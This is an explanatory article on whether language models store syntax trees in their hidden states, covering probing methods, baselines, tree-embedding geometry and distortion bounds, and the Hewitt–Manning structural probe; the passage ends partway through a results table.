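# Syntax Trees and Other Non-Euclidean Structures as Features in Vector Spaces

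## Background on trees, vectors and probes

A language model turns each word of its input into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand real numbers, and every later step of the computation takes in vectors and produces new ones. Linguists describe the same input with trees, which consist of nodes joined by edges so that exactly one path connects any two nodes. A vector can change by arbitrarily small amounts, while a tree either has a given edge or lacks it, so it is not obvious how a network could represent a tree with vectors. Mathematicians and computer scientists have devised several ways to do this, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have looked for them in language models.

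### Trees, distance and depth

The dependency tree of the sentence "The chef bought fresh bread" has five nodes, one per word. Each edge links a word to its head, the word it depends on. "The" depends on "chef", and "fresh" depends on "bread". Both "chef" and "bread" depend on the verb "bought", which is the root of the tree because it has no head.

A constituency tree of the same sentence groups words into phrases. "The chef" and "fresh bread" are each phrases; "bought" joins with "fresh bread" to make a verb phrase, which joins with "The chef" to make the sentence. The five words are the leaves, and the four nodes above them are phrases with no word of their own. This makes the tree harder to find in a network, which has vectors for the words but none set aside for the phrases. A common solution is to convert the constituency tree into a dependency tree. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing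 and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with constituency trees.

In a taxonomy, the nodes are concepts and the edges mean "is a kind of". An owl is a kind of bird, and a trout is a kind of fish. Birds and fish are both kinds of animal, so the tree branches at "animal". Unlike a dependency tree, which belongs to a single sentence, a taxonomy stays the same from one sentence to the next.

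Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two nodes. In the dependency tree above, "bought" and "bread" are at distance 1, although "fresh" comes between them in the sentence. "The" and "fresh" are at distance 4, on a path through "chef", "bought" and "bread". Depth is the number of edges between a node and the root: 0 for "bought", 1 for "chef" and "bread", and 2 for "The" and "fresh". Hewitt and Manning (2019) point out in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that these two quantities are enough to rebuild a dependency tree. Any two words at distance 1 share an edge, and the deeper word is the dependent.

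Tree distance also reflects relationships between words that matter for meaning. A blog post on the same work, Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who has run out. In the tree, "chef" and "was" are neighbours despite the five words between them. A model that has to predict how the story continues would do better with some record of this connection.

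### Hidden states and features

Older word vectors, such as GloVe's, gave a word the same numbers wherever it appeared. Much of this research is based on ELMo and BERT, two English language models from 2018. These models instead compute a new vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer, using the text around it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. It has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger.

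Researchers use "feature" loosely. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, let it cover any concept or relation in the input that someone tries to measure in a network's internal vectors or to change by editing them. Examples are the grammatical number of a noun, the sentiment of a film review and the Golden Gate Bridge. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions in the space of hidden states. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum:

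x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the hidden state, each v is a direction of length 1 for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, usually zero. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with v₁ is roughly a₁, so reading a feature is easy. The number of features m may exceed the number of dimensions, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the paper that made the hypothesis popular, uses the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions.

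Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. Smith regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, and warns that finding many directions is little evidence that no other kinds of feature exist. Some AI safety plans rely on the strong form, in particular the proposal to list every feature of a model and check whether each is harmless. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the "some" features it covers. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data set for each claim.

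Trees put pressure on the picture of a hidden state as a sum of directions, because a sum has no order. Give "cats", "chase" and "dogs" one fixed vector each and add them up:

cats + chase + dogs = dogs + chase + cats

Adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code, so no method of reading that code can recover who is chasing whom. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, and call the underlying model a "bag of features". Real networks are not limited to such a model, because they receive word order as part of their input and can compute new features from it. But to tell the two sentences apart, they have to do more than add up word vectors. For instance, they could multiply each word's vector with a vector for its role in the sentence.

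### Three tasks under one name

Papers may mean quite different things by "embedding a tree". Hewitt and Manning treat each word in a sentence as a node with its own vector. The arrangement of these vectors is supposed to reproduce the tree, so that words close together in the tree are also close together in space. The tree can be seen only by comparing the words' hidden states, since no single hidden state contains it. Because each sentence has its own tree, Hewitt and Manning look for one way of measuring distance that works for all sentences.

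Storing a whole tree in one vector is another job. All the words and their places must be recoverable from a single list of numbers, and distances between points need not come into it. Wattenberg and Viégas sketch a simple method. Choose two fixed random matrices, M₁ for left children and M₂ for right children, and compute the vector of a parent as M₁ times its left child plus M₂ times its right child. For "cats chase dogs", the phrase "chase dogs" becomes M₁chase + M₂dogs, and the sentence becomes

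M₁cats + M₂M₁chase + M₂M₂dogs

Swapping the two animals changes the result, because "cats" is now multiplied by M₂M₂ instead of M₁. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for this encoding in real networks, but do not report finding it.

Placing a taxonomy differs from both because there is only one tree and it does not depend on the sentence. The aim is to find where "bird" lies relative to "owl" and "animal".

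Results for one task do not carry over to another. For example, points in ordinary Euclidean space cannot reproduce tree distances exactly once a node has three neighbours. This is an obstacle to placing the words of a sentence as points at matching distances, but it does not affect the matrix method, which packs the sentence into one vector and does not require any distances to match.

### Probes and what they show

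Researchers usually look for information in hidden states with a probe, a second, much smaller model trained to predict a property of the text from those states alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher freezes a trained model, runs text through it, collects the hidden states at some layer, and trains the probe on them. The property might be each word's part of speech or its distance from every other word in the syntax tree. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, the researcher may conclude that a probe of that kind can predict the property from the hidden states.

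A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the procedure does not examine how the model produces its output. Belinkov cites experiments in which a probe could read a property from a model's hidden states even though the original task gave the model no reason to learn it. Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, in which researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, and found that only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they coded, 85% recovered syntactic information, though positive results are also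 easier to publish. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 models and found that probe scores for syntax did not predict how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart.

Even the modest conclusion that the information is readable needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this, giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label so that a probe can score well only by memorising each word's label. On hidden states from ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an extra non-linear layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The control task shows that the second probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its high score on the real task is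 weak evidence about ELMo.

The standard score for dependency trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. The probe predicts a distance for every pair of words. An algorithm then builds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance, and UUAS is the share of the true edges that appear in it. Punctuation does not count, and neither does the direction or grammatical type of an edge. For example, "The chef bought fresh bread" has four true edges, The–chef, chef–bought, bought–bread and fresh–bread. If the predicted tree has bought–fresh in place of bought–bread but is otherwise correct, it contains three of the four true edges, and the UUAS is 75%.

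That predicted tree links each word to the next one. This rule uses no grammar but scores 75% on this sentence, so a UUAS means little without a baseline, a score from some method that should not be able to find the tree. On the Penn Treebank's test sentences, Hewitt and Manning got 48.9% by linking neighbouring words. Their probe got 26.8% from ELMo's context-free word vectors, which contain no information about word order, and 59.8% after those vectors had passed through a layer with random, untrained weights. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees behind this surprisingly high score and found mostly chains with simple deviations. A trained model has to beat about 60% before its score is much evidence of what it learned in training.

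### When a search finds nothing

Baselines guard against seeing a tree that is not there, but the risk of missing a real one gets less attention. Every search assumes something about the tree's form, for example that the feature is a direction or that straight-line distance in the vector space equals tree distance. When a search finds nothing, the model may lack the tree, or the search may have assumed the wrong geometry. The question of which explanation is right recurs throughout the work on trees in vector spaces.

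A linear search can fail because of how a network arranges information, as one small and unusually clear case shows. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older kind, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The input reaches the output only through one hidden state, so that state must contain the sequence. The two smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in that state, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences without a mistake. Csordás and colleagues then looked for a separate set of directions for each position, testing each candidate by swapping its contents between two inputs, but the success rate was 0%. These networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, so any direction mixed information from several positions. Interventions that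 followed this layout worked 83% and 87% of the time. In the largest network, with 1,024 numbers, the search for directions succeeded every time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines features that escape a linear search as those that some decoder, but no linear decoder, can recover to within a set tolerance.

A linear probe can also fail because it targets the wrong feature, even when the model represents the relevant information linearly. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which suggested that the model used a non-linear code. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the researchers instead used it to classify stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

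Csordás and colleagues knew that their networks stored the sequence, because the networks could not have done the task otherwise. Nobody can be sure in the same way that a language model stores syntax trees. A model that makes verbs agree with their subjects may have the whole dependency tree in its hidden states, or it may rely on rougher cues that usually give the same answer.

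## Why tree distances do not fit Euclidean space but their square roots do

In the dependency tree of "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns depend on the verb and each article depends on its noun. The tree is a chain without branches: The – cat – chases – mouse – the. A chain fits on a line. Put the first article at 0, "cat" at 1, "chases" at 2, "mouse" at 3 and the second article at 4, and the distance between any two points equals the tree distance between the two words. The articles, for instance, are four edges apart in the tree and four units apart on the line. Such a placement is an isometric embedding, one that preserves every distance exactly. (It puts the second "the" after "mouse", but tree distance takes no account of word order.)

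Adding an adverb gives "The cat chases the mouse quickly". "Quickly" also depends on "chases", so the verb now has three neighbours. This tree has no isometric embedding in a Euclidean space of any dimension.

### Why three neighbours are too many

The tree distance is 1 from "cat" to "chases", 1 from "chases" to "mouse", and 2 from "cat" to "mouse". In Euclidean space, the two shorter distances can add up to the longer one only if "chases" lies on the straight segment between "cat" and "mouse". Since "chases" is one unit from each, it must be their midpoint. The position of "mouse" is therefore one unit past "chases", in the direction from "cat" to "chases".

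The same reasoning applies to "cat", "chases" and "quickly", so "quickly" would have to be at the same point as "mouse", although the two words are two edges apart in the tree.

This argument holds in any number of dimensions. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, use it to show that chains are the only trees that embed isometrically in Euclidean space. Every other tree has a node with at least three neighbours, and that node and three of its neighbours form the same four-point star. A verb with a subject, an object and an adverb forms this star, so few sentences of ordinary length have trees that can be embedded isometrically.

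### How bad the best approximation is

If an exact copy is impossible, a close one might still be useful. Mathematicians measure closeness by distortion. Each pair of nodes has a ratio, which is the distance between their points divided by their tree distance, and the distortion is the largest ratio divided by the smallest. Scaling the whole arrangement does not change the distortion, so a distortion of 1 means an exact copy up to scale.

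Linial notes in *Finite Metric Spaces* that the best arrangement of a star with three leaves lies in a plane, with the three edges at angles of 120°. If the edges have length 1, the leaves are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart instead of the tree distance of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.15.

A short calculation shows that no arrangement does better, and it covers stars of every size. Put the centre of a star with k leaves at the origin, let v₁, …, vₖ be the positions of the leaves, and choose the scale so that no edge is longer than 1. For any vectors,

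Σ |vᵢ − vⱼ|² = k Σ |vᵢ|² − |Σ vᵢ|² ≤ k²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of leaves. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so their average squared distance is at most 2k/(k − 1), and at least one pair is no further apart than the square root of that. Its tree distance is 2. The distortion is therefore at least

2 / √(2k/(k − 1)) = √(2 − 2/k)

The bound is 2/√3 again for three leaves and 1.34 for ten, and it rises towards √2 ≈ 1.41 as the number of leaves grows. Spreading the leaves out evenly, as the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of a triangle and a tetrahedron), achieves the bound for every k. With many leaves, the edges are almost perpendicular to one another, and the ends of two perpendicular edges of length 1 are √2 apart.

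Adding the example's two articles to the star does not increase its distortion. The tree can be drawn as three straight arms from "chases" at angles of 120°, with each article one unit beyond its noun. The articles are then 3.46 apart instead of 4, and "quickly" is 2.65 from each of them instead of 3. All the ratios of Euclidean distance to tree distance lie between 0.866 and 1, so the distortion of the six-word tree is still 1.15.

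### Large trees with unlimited dimensions

Stars never need a distortion above √2, but trees that keep branching can need more. The standard example is the complete binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that a complete binary tree of depth n needs a distortion of order √log n, regardless of the number of dimensions. He also found an arrangement of the nodes that achieves this order.

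*The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) gives a two-page proof that makes the collinearity argument quantitative. "Cat", "chases", "mouse" and "quickly" form what Linial and Saks call a fork, in which a path reaches a middle node and continues along two different branches of equal length. A deep binary tree contains forks with arms of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the middle node of a fork lies close to the midpoint of both paths, the two far ends lie too close together, so keeping them apart requires bending the paths at the middle node. But the edge lengths limit the total bending. The squared bends, each measured relative to the size of its fork and added up over forks of all sizes, cannot exceed the sum of the squared edge lengths. Since there are about log n sizes of fork, some fork has a relative bend of order 1/√log n or less, and its far ends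 are too close by about that factor.

A complete binary tree with n nodes has depth of about log n, so the bound is of order √log log n. Matoušek (1999), in *On embedding trees into uniformly convex Banach spaces*, proved that every tree with n nodes has an arrangement with distortion of at most this order. For trees whose edges all have length 1, *On the (β)-distortion of some infinite graphs* (2014) points out that Bourgain's construction gives a bound of order √log of the diameter, the largest distance in the tree. An arbitrary graph with n nodes can need a distortion of order log n, as Popescu (2026) recalls in *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics*, which extends the smaller bound from trees to some tree-like structures.

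Complete binary trees are also the only cause of large distortion. Lee, Naor and Peres (2007) proved in *Trees and Markov convexity* that an infinite tree can be arranged with finite distortion unless it contains arbitrarily large complete binary trees, exactly or in moderately distorted form.

For a sentence of 25 words, these theorems hardly matter. With natural logarithms, √log log n rises only from 1.08 at 25 nodes to 1.62 at a million. The theorems leave out constant factors, so these values are not themselves distortions. *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) includes the constant and shows that, to leading order, the distortion for depth d is at least √(log₂ d)/(2√2). This bound exceeds 1, the distortion of a perfect copy, only when the depth exceeds 256, and a complete binary tree that deep has more than 10⁷⁷ nodes. The largest complete binary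 tree that fits in a 25-word sentence has depth 3, because depth 4 needs 31 nodes.

The bound for stars does apply to sentences, so any sentence tree that branches has a distortion of at least 1.15. To find the exact minimum for a particular sentence, one can use an efficient algorithm described by Linial, based on semidefinite programming, that computes the minimum for any finite table of distances to any desired precision.

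### Large trees in a fixed number of dimensions

A tree can need more distortion when the space has few dimensions, because there is less room to spread out its points. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) uses a volume argument to show that a star with n nodes needs distortion of order n^(1/d) in d dimensions. In the plane this is √n, and the paper proves that distortion of order √n is enough for every tree with edges of length 1.

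The same argument works for a complete binary tree of depth 10, which has 1,024 leaves. Suppose that it lies in the plane with distortion D, and choose the scale so that no distance is smaller than in the tree and none is more than D times as large. Any two leaves are at least two edges apart in the tree, so their points are at least 2 apart, and discs of radius 1 around them do not overlap. Every leaf is ten edges from the root, so its point is within 10D of the root's point. All 1,024 discs therefore fit inside one disc of radius 10D + 1. Comparing areas gives

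1,024 ≤ (10D + 1)²

so 32 ≤ 10D + 1, and D is at least 3.1. At depth 20, the same comparison gives at least 51. The number of leaves doubles with every level, while the area within reach of the root grows only with the square of the depth. A flat drawing of a large tree therefore has to crowd some leaves together or stretch some edges, whatever the quality of the vectors behind it. Hyperbolic space, where the available room also grows exponentially, avoids this problem.

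Adding dimensions quickly weakens this restriction. In three dimensions, the comparison no longer restricts the tree of depth 10. In the 768 dimensions of the smaller BERT model, it would begin to restrict trees only at a depth of more than 10,000. Lack of room is a good reason to distrust two-dimensional pictures of trees, but it doesn't prevent a language model's hidden states from storing a sentence's tree.

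### Square roots fit exactly

The probe Hewitt and Manning used on language models compares tree distance with the square of Euclidean distance, not the distance itself, and they left open why the square should work. Coenen and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. They call a placement of nodes a Pythagorean embedding if the squared Euclidean distance between any two nodes equals their tree distance, and they prove that every tree with n nodes has one in n − 1 dimensions.

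The construction gives every edge an axis of its own. Put the root at the origin. To get from a node to one of its children, take a step of length 1 along the axis of the edge between them. A node then has a 1 on the axis of each edge between it and the root, and a 0 on all the others. The six-word example has five edges, so it needs five axes:

| Word | chases–cat | cat–The | chases–mouse | mouse–the | chases–quickly |
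|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the vector of the second article from that of the first gives (1, 1, −1, −1, 0). Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which equals the tree distance between the articles.

This works for any two nodes in any tree. An edge above both nodes puts a 1 in both vectors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An edge above only one of them leaves a 1 or a −1, and these edges are exactly the ones on the path between the two nodes. The squared length of the difference is therefore the number of edges on the path. Similarly, the squared length of a node's vector is its depth, and the inner product of two nodes' vectors is the number of edges that their paths from the root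 share.

Biologists came across the same fact while studying evolutionary trees. In 2011, de Vienne and colleagues published the observation that the square roots of the distances between species on such a tree always fit Euclidean space. The original argument relied on a model of how traits evolve and had a gap. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (Layer and Rhodes, 2016) replaces it with the construction above, extended to edges of different lengths by giving an edge of length w a coordinate of √w instead of 1.

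Layer and Rhodes work with trees in which only the leaves are observable species and the inner nodes are ancestors without data. They show that the leaves alone can serve as points, and that the distances between them still determine the whole tree. The words of a constituency tree can therefore have a Pythagorean embedding without vectors for the phrases.

A Pythagorean embedding has high distortion by the ordinary definition. Neighbouring words are 1 apart and the two articles are 2 apart instead of 4, so the distortion is 2, compared with 1.15 for the flat drawing with three arms. In general, the distortion of a Pythagorean embedding is the square root of the tree's diameter. But the embedding preserves all the information about tree distances, because squaring any embedded distance gives the exact tree distance. Recovering every tree distance exactly from the distances in the flat drawing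 would require a formula worked out for that particular tree. Distortion measures how closely the embedded distances match the tree distances directly, which is unnecessary for a network or probe that can square a number.

### Why fewer dimensions cannot be exact

Moving, rotating or reflecting all the 0/1 vectors together gives other Pythagorean embeddings, since the distances between the points don't change. Every Pythagorean embedding of the tree can be obtained this way, and none uses fewer dimensions, because all the edges must be perpendicular to each other.

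For two edges that meet, this is Pythagoras' theorem read backwards. "Cat" and "mouse" are each at distance 1 from "chases", and the square of the distance between them is 2 = 1 + 1, so the angle at "chases" is a right angle. For edges that do not meet, the following identity holds for any four points a, b, c and d:

2 (a − b) · (c − d) = |a − d|² + |b − c|² − |a − c|² − |b − d|²

Let the edge from "The" to "cat" run from a to b, and the edge from "mouse" to its article run from c to d. In a Pythagorean embedding, squared distances equal tree distances, so the right-hand side is 4 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 0 and the two edges are perpendicular. The same cancellation occurs for any two edges of any tree, because if their near ends are m edges apart, the four distances are m + 2, m, m + 1 and m + 1.

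A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, and the Pythagorean embedding gives each edge its own perpendicular direction, so it needs n − 1 dimensions. A 25-word sentence therefore needs 24 dimensions. Even a chain such as "The cat chases the mouse", which fits on a line under ordinary distance, needs four dimensions in this embedding. Layer and Rhodes prove the stronger result that any k nodes of a tree span exactly k − 1 dimensions, and that two parts of a tree with no edge in common lie in perpendicular subspaces.

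A hidden state of 768 numbers has room for the tree of a 769-word sentence, so the requirement is mild if syntax can use the whole space. But the tree may have to share the space with everything else the model represents, and if it gets only a small part, the embedding has to be approximate.

### City-block distance needs no square

The same 0/1 vectors also show that the obstacle to an isometric embedding is the straight-line measure of distance, not the use of real-valued vectors. The L1 or city-block distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of their difference. The difference between the two articles, (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), has a city-block length of 4, equal to the tree distance. Every coordinate of such a difference is 1, −1 or 0, so the absolute values always have the same total as the squares, which is the tree distance. Every tree therefore has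 an isometric embedding under city-block distance.

The collinearity argument relies on exactly one point being halfway between two others, as in Euclidean space. It fails for city-block distance because many shortest routes join opposite corners of a grid, and these routes have different midpoints.

City-block distance also needs few dimensions. Aksoy, Kilic and Koçak (2020), in *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees into (ℝ^n, d_1) and (ℝ^n, d_∞)*, proved that a tree has an isometric embedding in n dimensions under this distance if and only if it has at most 2n leaves. The limit is 2n because each axis can hold two arms, one in each direction. The example has three leaves, the two articles and "quickly", so two dimensions are enough. "Chases" can go at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0), the first article at (2, 0), "mouse" at (−1, 0), the second article at (−2, 0) and "quickly" at (0, 1). The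 distance from the first article to "quickly" is then 2 + 1 = 3 blocks, as in the tree. Aksoy and colleagues also note that trees that branch do not fit if the distance raises coordinate differences to any finite power above 1, because there is then only one shortest route between two points, as in Euclidean space.

Lee and colleagues use a construction that connects the 0/1 vectors to the low-distortion arrangements. It colours the edges so that each colour covers one unbroken stretch of a path down from the root, and gives each colour an axis. A node's coordinate on that axis is the number of edges of that colour between it and the root. City-block distances always equal tree distances, but how closely Euclidean distances match them depends on the colouring. Giving every edge its own colour produces the 0/1 vectors, with a distortion of 2 in the example. Using one colour for each of the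 three arms reduces the distortion to 1.41, with the articles at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and "quickly" at (0, 0, 1). Long stretches of a single colour bring Euclidean distance closer to tree distance, but no colouring of a complete binary tree provides enough of them.

City-block distance is less practical for searching a network because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the plane in the example by 45° changes the distance between "cat" and "chases" from 1 to 1.41. Squared Euclidean distance stays the same under any rotation, so a researcher can look for a Pythagorean embedding without first knowing which direction represents each edge.

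### Whether another power would do

Between plain distance, which fails, and squared distance, which works, there are other powers. Coenen and colleagues define a power-p embedding as a placement f of the nodes such that

|f(x) − f(y)|ᵖ = d(x, y)

for all nodes x and y, where d is tree distance. An isometric embedding is the case p = 1 and a Pythagorean embedding the case p = 2. Could p = 1.5 work as well?

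For small trees it can. In a power-p embedding of a star, every leaf is at distance 1 from the centre, and any two leaves must be 2^(1/p) apart. The calculation for distortion showed that k leaves at distance 1 cannot all be further apart than √(2k/(k − 1)). The two conditions are compatible only if

p ≥ 2 / (1 + log₂(k/(k − 1)))

A star with two leaves is a chain, and the lowest possible power for it is 1. The lowest power rises to 1.26 with three leaves, such as the neighbours of "chases", to 1.51 with five and to 1.74 with ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of leaves grows. No power below 2 therefore works for all trees, as Coenen and colleagues prove with the same kind of star. Doust and Weston (2007) had found the exact threshold for stars, expressed in other terms, in *Enhanced negative type for finite metric trees*.

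Their terms go back to work by Isaac Schoenberg in the 1930s on which tables of distances fit Euclidean space. In the case that matters here, Schoenberg's theorem states that n objects have a placement whose squared Euclidean distances equal given numbers d(xᵢ, xⱼ) if and only if

Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ηᵢ ηⱼ ≤ 0

for every choice of weights η₁, …, ηₙ that add up to zero, where the sum runs over all i and j. Mathematicians call this condition negative type.

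A second proof that trees have Pythagorean embeddings uses no coordinates. It assigns the nodes weights that add up to zero, multiplies each tree distance by the weights of its two nodes, and sums over all ordered pairs. An embedding exists if this sum is never positive, whatever the weights. A tree distance counts the edges between two nodes, so the sum can be computed edge by edge. Removing an edge splits the tree into two parts. If the weights in one part add up to S, those in the other add up to −S, and the edge contributes −2S² to the sum. No edge's contribution is positive, so the sum is never positive.

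It also cannot be zero unless all the weights are zero. This leaves a little slack, which Doust and Weston measured. They showed that every finite tree still satisfies the condition if one raises its distances to a power slightly above 1, which amounts to a power-p embedding with p slightly below 2. How far below 2 depends on the tree, and no single p below 2 works for every finite tree.

Trees also have embeddings for every power above 2, because Schoenberg also proved that an object with a power-p embedding has a power-q embedding for every q greater than p. But the edges in these embeddings are no longer perpendicular. In the power-3 embedding of a star, for example, they meet at about 78°. Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of such embeddings for trees in general.

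The square is thus the lowest power that works for every tree, and it has the simplest geometry, so it is a natural choice for a single rule that has to cover all sentences. A trained network could still use another power, because higher powers always work and most sentences are small enough for a somewhat lower one to work too. Only measurements of hidden states can show whether a network follows the square, or whether it has an arrangement of this kind at all.

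### Random directions are nearly good enough

An exact Pythagorean embedding requires a perpendicular direction for every edge, but Coenen and colleagues show that in a space with many dimensions, a network hardly needs to coordinate its vectors to get this structure approximately. In what they call a random branch embedding, each edge has a random vector whose d coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The root is at the origin, and every other node is at its parent's position plus the vector of the edge between them.

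It is close to Pythagorean because random vectors in many dimensions have almost the same length, here 1, and are almost perpendicular. The difference between two nodes that are m edges apart is a sum of m independent random vectors, some with a minus sign. Its squared length has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d). (Coenen and colleagues give a different expression for the standard deviation, which does not follow from their definition.) In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is about 5% of the tree distance, so the squared distance between the two articles in the example would typically be between 3.8 and 4.2. In ten dimensions the standard deviation is 45%, and the tree would be hard to recognise.

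The construction places each word using only the position of its head and a fresh random vector. A network could therefore in principle build it without access to the whole sentence, although this does not show that any network does.

Giving up exactness also reduces the number of dimensions a tree requires. An exact embedding needs one dimension per edge, but an approximate one can use nearly perpendicular directions, as superposition does. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any n points in Euclidean space can be mapped into on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions while changing distances by a factor of at most about 1 + ε. This bound cannot be improved much, even for n perpendicular unit vectors. *On the Impossibility of Dimension Reduction for Doubling Subsets of ℓ_p, p>2* (2013) cites Noga Alon's result that they need at least on the order of (log n)/(ε² log(1/ε)) dimensions.

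The number of dimensions needed drops further if the points only have to show which words are neighbours. Altschuler, Dodos and colleagues (2025), in *A Universal Threshold for Geometric Embeddings of Trees*, looked for placements in which two nodes are at most 1 apart if they share an edge and more than 1 apart if they do not. For large trees with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node, this requires on the order of log N / log log N dimensions, where N is the number of nodes. Their construction is similar to the random branch embedding. It gives each edge a random vector and places each node at the sum of the vectors on its path from the root, plus a little noise.

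A minimum spanning tree computed from such a placement would contain exactly the true edges, because they are all shorter than every other connection. Its UUAS would be 100% even if the distances between words not joined by an edge bore little relation to the tree. A high UUAS is therefore evidence that a probe can find the edges, but not that the points form a Pythagorean embedding. Testing for such an embedding requires comparing the longer distances as well.

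## How the structural probe reads dependency trees from BERT

Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test whether some part of BERT's hidden-state space contains the syntax tree. The distance between two full hidden states is unlikely to match the tree, because it reflects everything that the model represents about the two words, including their meanings.

The probe is a matrix B that multiplies each hidden state h. If h has m numbers and B has k rows, Bh is a point in k dimensions. B can discard directions that are irrelevant to syntax and stretch or shrink the others. The probe predicts that the tree distance between words i and j is

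‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared Euclidean distance between their points. With perfect predictions, the points would form a Pythagorean embedding of the sentence's tree.

Training adjusts B and leaves BERT unchanged. Hewitt and Manning used gradient descent to minimise

Σ (1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where the outer sum runs over sentences and the inner sum over all pairs of words, d is tree distance, and n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The trees came from the Penn Treebank, whose standard training portion has 39,832 sentences. BERT splits some words into pieces, so Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of the pieces to get one vector per word.

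A separate matrix predicts the depth of each word as ‖Bh‖². The distance probe cannot predict depth because it uses only differences between hidden states. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in a sentence leaves the distances unchanged but changes the lengths ‖Bh‖, which determine the predicted depths.

### One sentence from start to finish

"The chef bought fresh bread" has five words, which form ten pairs. BERT-large produces a hidden state of 1,024 numbers for each word, and B maps each hidden state to a point. The table compares the true distances with predictions invented for illustration.

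| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The – chef | 1 | 0.9 |
| The – bought | 2 | 2.2 |
| The – fresh | 4 | 3.6 |
| The – bread | 3 | 3.3 |
| chef – bought | 1 | 1.3 |
| chef – fresh | 3 | 2.9 |
| chef – bread | 2 | 2.4 |
| bought – fresh | 2 | 1.7 |
| bought – bread | 1 | 1.4 |
| fresh – bread | 1 | 0.8 |

The errors add up to 2.7. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 5², so this sentence contributes 0.22 to the loss.

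An algorithm can build a minimum spanning tree from the predicted distances by going through the word pairs from the smallest distance to the largest and joining each pair unless a path already connects the two words. Here it joins "fresh" and "bread" (0.8), "The" and "chef" (0.9), "chef" and "bought" (1.3), and "bought" and "bread" (1.4). These are the four true edges, so the UUAS is 100%. If the prediction for "bought" and "bread" had been 1.8, the algorithm would have joined "bought" and "fresh" (1.7) first and lost a true edge. Errors in the longer distances matter less. For example, the prediction for "The" and "fresh" could fall from 3.6 to 1.5 without changing the tree.

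The depth probe gives each edge in the tree a direction. Suppose it predicts depths of 0.3 for "bought", 1.1 for "chef", 1.2 for "bread", 1.8 for "fresh" and 2.1 for "The". Then "bought" is the root because it has the lowest value, and "The" depends on "chef" because "The" is deeper.

### Scores and baselines

Hewitt and Manning tested every layer of ELMo and of both versions of BERT. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank's test sentences, with the baselines first. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the predicted and true values. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same.

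| Source of the prediction | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbouring words | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
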